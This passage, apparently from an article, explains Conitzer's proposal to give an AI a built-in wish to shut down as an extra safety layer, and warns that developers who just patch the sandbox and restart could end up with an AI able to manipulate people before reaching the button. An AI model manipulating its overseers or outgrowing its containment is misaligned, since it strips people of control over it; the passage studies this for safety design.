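Conitzer presents the method as one layer of protection among several. Designers could make the AI's ordinary work as safe as they can, then add the wish to shut down in case they had underestimated the AI. Even if they missed some dangerous abilities, the AI might use another ability to reach the shutdown button first. The extra layer is useful only if developers treat a shutdown as a warning. A company under pressure to deliver could instead strengthen the inner sandbox slightly and restart the AI. After several rounds, the AI might be able to manipulate people before it could reach the button.
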